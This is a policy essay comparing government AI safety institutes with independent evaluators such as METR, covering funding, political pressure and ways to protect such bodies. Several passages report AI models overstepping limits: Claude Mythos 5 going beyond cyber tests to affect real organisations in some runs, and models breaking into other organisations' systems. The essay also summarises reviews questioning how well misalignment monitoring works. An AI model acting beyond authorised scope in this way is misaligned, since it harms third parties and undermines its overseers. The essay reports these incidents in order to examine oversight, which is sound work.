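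The UK institute can publish this kind of work. On 4 August it reported on the incident in its own cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. A further independent report appeared on the institute's website in October. But the institute already had the evidence, because it had run the tests itself. For the Hugging Face case, OpenAI would have had to open its records to officials of a foreign government. The US centre could not have published anything, because the White House had stopped it from doing so in June. A company that fears legal action may also prefer to let in a nonprofit, since government investigators have colleagues who could take it to court.

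### The review of Anthropic's risk report

In August, Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. It reasoned that the models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought its safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

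In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, three METR researchers (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument in October using only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

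That is an uncomfortable reason for agreeing with Anthropic, because models' abilities are growing quickly and, if METR is right, the strongest part of the argument will be the first to stop being true.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments. If Anthropic had vetoed the review, the public might never have known what the reviewers thought.

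This review would have been the hardest of the three for a government institute to publish. British ministers had ruled out certifying systems as safe, and publicly judging a company's safety argument comes close to that. The US centre is industry's main contact in government, so it is unlikely to publicly criticise an American company.

### The November measurements

METR is best known for the "time horizon", which measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Staff estimate how long each task takes a human expert, have the model attempt the same tasks, and fit a logistic curve to the results. If *p* is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, the curve is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log *t*, where *a* and *b* differ between models. The time horizon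 is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half, so a model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the tasks that take a person 27 hours.

METR's *Why donate?* reports that time horizons doubled about every seven months for six years. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer tasks and estimated the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow about tenfold a year, up from about threefold. The best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks whose answers are easy to check.

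Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can do a researcher's whole job, though Kinniment and colleagues found that models were also improving on tasks that need judgement.

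The UK institute already publishes a similar measure for hacking tasks, and the US centre could have done so until June. This work depended less on companies' consent than the other two pieces did, because METR tested models that were already public.

### What a company can hold back

On 5 November, METR published a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports its main conclusion that abilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

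Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this was to keep information from rival developers. METR had secured the right to disclose removals and to say whether its conclusions depended on the removed material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore knows roughly what is missing, which it does not when a government classifies a test.

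METR has kept its access while criticising Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), published in May, judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR far more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November study, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

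*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

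METR's published criticisms partly answer the point about social ties, but Gyges is right about authority, because Anthropic granted the access and can end it.

Outside scrutiny has had some effect even when it can be revoked. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, it found a set it had missed, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

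### When a donor disappears

The $71 million METR raised in 2026 consists of commitments, and AI safety groups have had commitments fall through before. In February 2022 the charitable foundation of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, launched the Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly up to $1 billion. By September it had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes.

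FTX collapsed over a few days in November. The fund's staff resigned on the 10th, saying the fund would be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. It is unclear how much of the $160 million had reached the recipients.

Groups that had already received FTX money could also lose it, because a bankrupt company's managers can try to recover recent payments for its creditors. FTX's bankruptcy managers sought records from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that had received $6.5 million, and tried to recover about $5 million from Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs a Berkeley campus where many AI safety researchers meet. ARC, where METR was still a team, said it would return a $1.25 million grant because it believed the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors.

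Open Philanthropy, which had funded most of the Future of Humanity Institute's growth, paused most new commitments in these fields while it worked out what it could afford. It then invited applications from groups that had lost FTX funding. It gave the Center for AI Safety about $5 million that month, and the following May the centre published a warning about the risk of extinction from AI, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. ARC also continued, and its evaluation team became METR a year after FTX collapsed.

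The field recovered quickly because one very large donor remained, but many groups became more dependent on that donor as a result. METR has a wider range of donors, so it is better protected than most of those groups were in 2022. But a crash in technology shares could still hurt several of its donors at once, and $71 million in pledges would be hard to replace in a year when every other group was also looking for money.

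### Pressure from governments

No minister appoints METR's head or edits its reports. The US government's clearest leverage over it is its tax exemption, which lets American donors deduct their gifts. Federal law forbids the president to ask the tax authority to audit a particular taxpayer, and a charity that loses its exemption can go to court. Even so, Donald Trump announced in May 2025 that he would take away Harvard's exemption, and that September he told the tax authority to make sure that no exempt organisation was financing political violence. Neither step was aimed at AI safety groups, but each could make donors nervous.

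There is less evidence of pressure on AI safety nonprofits. In November 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican about to chair the Commerce Committee, asked the attorney general to look into whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, which left Oxford in 2021, should have registered as a foreign agent. Collin Burns's removal from the US centre suggests that a researcher can lose a government post over ties to an AI company. Former METR staff might face similar suspicion, although METR takes no money from AI companies.

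In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, saying it wanted to know whether Musk was behind them. A small nonprofit may not have the lawyers or time to answer a subpoena.

METR has not announced any investigation or tax dispute, though it has disclosed smaller problems, such as the theft of a key to its AI accounts. It still lists itself as a member of the NIST consortium whose terms the Trump administration rewrote in 2025. In September 2026 its president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on the Hugging Face incident.

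A government that wanted to weaken METR would probably find it easier to put pressure on AI companies than on METR itself. The White House could ask the companies to withhold new models from METR, as it did with the British institute. METR could still measure time horizons by testing public models, but it could not repeat the Hugging Face investigation or review another confidential risk report.

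## Arguments for and against doing safety research inside government

METR works inside AI companies and criticises them publicly, and no minister can order it to stop. A government that wanted safety research could pay groups like METR to do it. The founders of the first government institutes had reasons for building their own, which can now be tested against three years of evidence.

### The case the founders made

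In its first progress report, published in September 2023, 11 weeks after Ian Hogarth began building it, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) argued that a neutral third party had to develop the tests, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Hogarth also responded to doubts that the state could do this work, quoting Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who had said that May that nobody in government could get AI right. Schmidt had a point, since the department employed only one researcher on advanced AI when Hogarth arrived, a student who had paused his PhD.

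A charity can also be neutral, as with ARC Evals, the team that became METR and one of the taskforce's first partners. The case for doing safety research inside government therefore rests on what a charity would struggle to get: secret information, authority over companies, public money and the prime minister's attention.

The strongest argument for doing this research inside government is access to classified information, which weapons tests need. Hogarth put the director of GCHQ and a deputy national security adviser on the taskforce's advisory board, alongside academics such as Yoshua Bengio. In *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a think-tank study, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) suggested that the institutes may have benefited from sensitive information that other agencies would not give to outsiders. They hedged because the evidence is itself secret, so this advantage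 is plausible but hard to measure.

Early evidence supported the argument that government authority helps safety researchers get access to models. By September 2023, before the British taskforce had published any tests, the leading companies had promised it deep access to their models. Araujo and colleagues suggest that companies cooperate voluntarily because refusing risks a law that forces them to. That threat fades if no law ever comes, and British ministers have been discussing one since 2024. In September 2026, the US government's authority mattered most. After the White House asked companies to hold back models, the British testers waited 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The wait ended because the Trump administration changed its mind, according to the Telegraph report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses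 course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Days later METR, which has no authority over anyone, began working inside Anthropic.

Public money arrived on a scale that donors had not matched. Sunak's first £100 million was more than seven times the largest gift that the Future of Humanity Institute ever received, and it could not vanish in a bankruptcy as FTX's money did. But public funding was hard to track. Two policy institutes published conflicting figures for the British institute's funding to 2030 a month apart in 2024. Araujo and colleagues gave £100 million, while the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) gave £400 million. The larger figure is probably right, because it comes to about £65 million a year, close to what the Associated Press's comparison with the US centre implies. The Tony Blair Institute asked for the British institute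 to publish its funding and spending, which would also make a quiet cut easier to spot. Public funding also depends on what the government wants to spend, and the US centre received only $10 million a year.

Of the arguments for working inside government, the chance to advise leaders directly has the clearest evidence. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and the taskforce's director, Oliver Ilott, came straight from running the prime minister's domestic private office. Three years later, while the institute was briefing him, Andy Burnham pressed the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on what they were seeing in their own research, according to the Prime Minister's Office. METR can publish a report or send testimony to a Senate committee, but it can't expect a national leader to build a policy around its letter within a day. Some state bodies can't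 expect that either. Chris Fall briefed officials about Anthropic's model in June, but other people decided what happened to it.

### Objections and replies

The White House showed that a government can suppress its own scientists' findings when it halted the US centre's reports. Defenders of government safety research can answer that companies also withhold evidence, as Anthropic did with some of METR's. But METR had negotiated the right to say that something was missing, while NIST's scientists had no one with whom they could negotiate such a right.

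A better reply is that a state body seldom works alone. The British institute published its findings on Mythos two months before the American halt. Outside partners can also speak when officials can't. In 2023 the taskforce named Heidy Khlaaf to lead its work with the security company Trail of Bits, and she later attacked the institute's 2025 partnership with the defence laboratory.

Another objection is that ministers can redirect the institutes' research. Araujo and colleagues thought that the institutes had avoided political complications by staying out of regulation. That did not protect the American institute, whose duties Howard Lutnick rewrote eight months after their paper was published. In September 2024 the Tony Blair Institute cautioned against defining the British institute's role only in terms of national security, and five months later Peter Kyle came close to doing that.

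The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the democratic argument for ministerial control, which is that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. That is hard to dispute, but deciding which risks to accept is different from deciding which to measure. If a minister stops scientists from measuring a risk, Parliament loses its say too, because MPs can't weigh a danger that nobody has studied.

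According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and did not examine jobs, privacy and inequality. But if the body had too little contact with the security agencies, the United States might first learn what a model can do from an adversary.

State institutes also depend on AI companies for access to the models they test and, in Britain, for some research money. The nonprofit METR depends on companies for access too, but a government can pass a law requiring access if they refuse. Most leading developers, however, are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

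People disagree about whether companies should pay for the testing. The Tony Blair Institute saw a strong case for exploring the idea, because firms in many other regulated sectors already contribute to safety tests. The Council on Foreign Relations warned that allies would hesitate to accept an American body as a judge of international standards if industry funded it. A compulsory levy paid into a common pot would reduce this problem because, unlike with voluntary contributions, no single firm could punish a bad result by withdrawing its money.

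Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose making the British institute less dependent by giving it more work that needs no early access. It already gives away Inspect, a software framework for testing AI models that other national institutes and independent evaluators use, including some in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, and to set the requirements that an accreditation body would use to certify firms. That would take a political decision to widen its remit. If a future minister redirected the institute, everyone who had downloaded Inspect could keep using it, an advantage that Cavanaugh and Camilleri don't mention.

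The last common complaint is that governments take researchers away from other organizations. They did at the start, when the taskforce recruited people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three groups that do safety research (Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human Compatible AI). This is less serious than it sounds, because many people never fully left their old jobs. Yarin Gal kept his Oxford post while he was the taskforce's research director, and two founders of the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project came on loan. People also move back out of government. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* features Peter Wallich, who advised the British institute on AI risk and now trains safety researchers at an American nonprofit, the Constellation Institute.

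The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) could lose staff to government institutes, but it considers the shortage of expertise worse inside government. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes expertise in government bodies as "uncomfortably scarce" and makes training people for them half of GovAI's mission. Government pay is lower than the private sector's, so the institutes are unlikely to outbid other employers. AI companies draw far more people away from every other kind of organisation that does safety research than the institutes do.

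### Ways to insulate a state body

Most of these objections would matter less if ministers had less control. Reformers have several ways to reduce that control, which other public bodies already use, with mixed results.

A fixed term for an agency's head is the most familiar safeguard against political interference, and the one that has failed most visibly in the United States. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which produces the monthly jobs figures, serves a four-year term, but in August 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Erika McEntarfer hours after a weak jobs report. Legal limits on dismissal may not hold either. Congress gave the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau a five-year term and allowed removal only for serious failings, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that the president could dismiss the director at will. The head of the Government Accountability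 Office is safer because that office belongs to Congress. In Britain, the chancellor needs the consent of a committee of MPs to dismiss the chair of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which forecasts the public finances. Parliament could copy that rule for the AI Security Institute with a few lines of legislation.

The same consumer bureau shows the limits of a protected budget. Congress let it draw money from the Federal Reserve, the central bank, so that its funding would not depend on a yearly vote. In February 2025 Trump's acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau did not need its next instalment, and that summer Congress cut the maximum it could draw by almost half. Guaranteed money protects a body from outsiders, but it's little use when the person in charge wants the body to shrink. An AI institute with a multi-year budget would therefore also need a protected director.

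A duty to publish looks sturdier. After McEntarfer's dismissal, the bureau released the next jobs report on schedule, and the figures were worse. Parliament requires the Office for Budget Responsibility to publish forecasts at least twice a year. In September 2022, Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without a forecast. The duty worked because everybody could see that the forecast was missing. Its absence helped to frighten investors, and Truss was out of office within two months. Labour later passed a law to stop governments from announcing such measures without a forecast.

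An AI institute can't publish everything it finds, but a workable duty to publish might cover the name of each model tested, the dates, the subjects and whether the institute had withheld any results, with the dangerous details left out. In its November study of Anthropic, METR came close to this with a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Such a duty would have made the American halt in June either illegal or very obvious.

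The Tony Blair Institute favoured making the AI institute an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run day to day. It wanted a law to make the institute independent, with "operational freedom and limited political control", but did not want it to be a regulator, because companies would stop trusting it. Its model was the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data, is legally independent of the health department and has no enforcement powers. It cited the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation as a warning, because that body was supposed to become independent, never did, and lost effectiveness as a result.

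A guardian who writes guidance is a limited precedent for a laboratory with over 100 technical staff. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk science and has its own AI safety programme, is closer in scale. A Conservative government created it through a 2022 act that stops ministers dissolving it for ten years, and Labour kept it and increased its funding. But ARIA has faced less political pressure than a testing body would, because it gives out grants and seldom has to tell ministers that a product they like is dangerous.

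ControlAI, a campaign group, wants the United States to go further and create a permanent, independent agency outside the Commerce Department that could regulate AI companies. Giving the agency that power could make it legally harder to protect its head from being fired by the president. The Supreme Court objected to such protection for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau partly because the bureau had so much power to enforce the law.

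Distance from government can also reduce an institute's influence. The British institute's most influential year came after Burnham moved it closer to him, and an arm's-length body might have had to wait longer for a meeting. The Government Accountability Office avoids this problem by answering to legislators. An independent institute that reported to Parliament could do the same, but MPs can't set up a cabinet committee.

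Governments can share safety research across countries without passing new laws at home. At the 2023 summit, 30 governments commissioned a scientific report on AI's dangers, with Bengio as chair. Any one of them could now disown the report without ending it. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has assessed climate science since 1988, has likewise continued since Trump ordered American withdrawal in January 2026. The AI report's first edition was more vulnerable, because the British institute produced it and a single British minister could have stopped it.

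When institutes in different countries run the same tests, the research is better protected against political change in any one country, although Araujo and colleagues worried about such duplication. There is too little of it now. Japan's institute announced in 2024 that it would not do its own research and development and planned to use other institutes' work instead. If the British and American governments both lost interest, Japan would have little to fall back on.

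### An example with invented numbers

Spreading safety research across several institutions only protects it if they don't all fail for the same reason. An example with invented probabilities illustrates how much this matters. Suppose that each year a government institute has a 25% chance of being redirected away from safety research, a university centre and a nonprofit each have a 10% chance, and the three risks are independent.

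1. The state home gets through one year with probability 0.75 and through four years with probability 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.316. The chance of a redirection at some point in the four years is 1 − 0.316 ≈ 0.684.
2. For the university centre it is 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.344, and the same for the nonprofit.
3. The chance that all three suffer one is 0.684 × 0.344 × 0.344 ≈ 0.081, or about 8%.

If there is also a 10% chance each year of a shock that redirects all three at once, the chance of at least one shock in four years is again 0.344. If no shock comes (probability 0.656), all three can still go wrong separately, with probability 0.081. The chance that all three go wrong is therefore 0.344 + 0.656 × 0.081 ≈ 0.397, or about 40%.

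Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter.

| Invented assumption | Chance of losing every home within four years |
|---|---|
| Separate risks only | 8% |
| Common shock of 10% a year added | 40% |
| With the shock, but the state home has no risk of its own | 34% |
| With the shock, and the state home is certain to be redirected | 42% |
| Common shock halved to 5% a year | 25% |
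| With the 10% shock, plus a fourth home that it also hits | 36% |
| With the 10% shock, plus a fourth home that it can't reach | 14% |

The state home's own risk matters little once there is a common shock. Raising that risk from zero to certainty changes the chance of losing every home by only eight percentage points, because a single shock is enough to lose them all, while separate misfortunes would have to hit each one. Both options for the fourth home in the table have a 10% yearly risk of their own.

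Organisations that do safety research, inside and outside government, share more funders and suppliers than they seem to. Open Philanthropy has funded an Oxford institute, a US government grant programme and several nonprofits. The British institute is one of METR's donors, so a minister who turned against safety research could hurt both. Almost all testers get models from Anthropic, OpenAI and a few rivals, and a request from Washington could cut off several of them in a week. A fall in AI companies' share prices could reduce the companies' contributions to British research and also hurt METR's donors.

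The example exaggerates in some ways. It counts a home as lost even if it recovers a year later, and few real shocks would hit a ministry, a university and a charity equally hard. FTX's collapse, for instance, did not affect the British government's funding. Still, a funder who wants safety research to survive should care more about who else pays for a new group and whose models it needs than about whether it is inside government. The closest match to the fourth home in the table's last row might be a university team that uses public research money to study open-weight models, since no company can take those models back.
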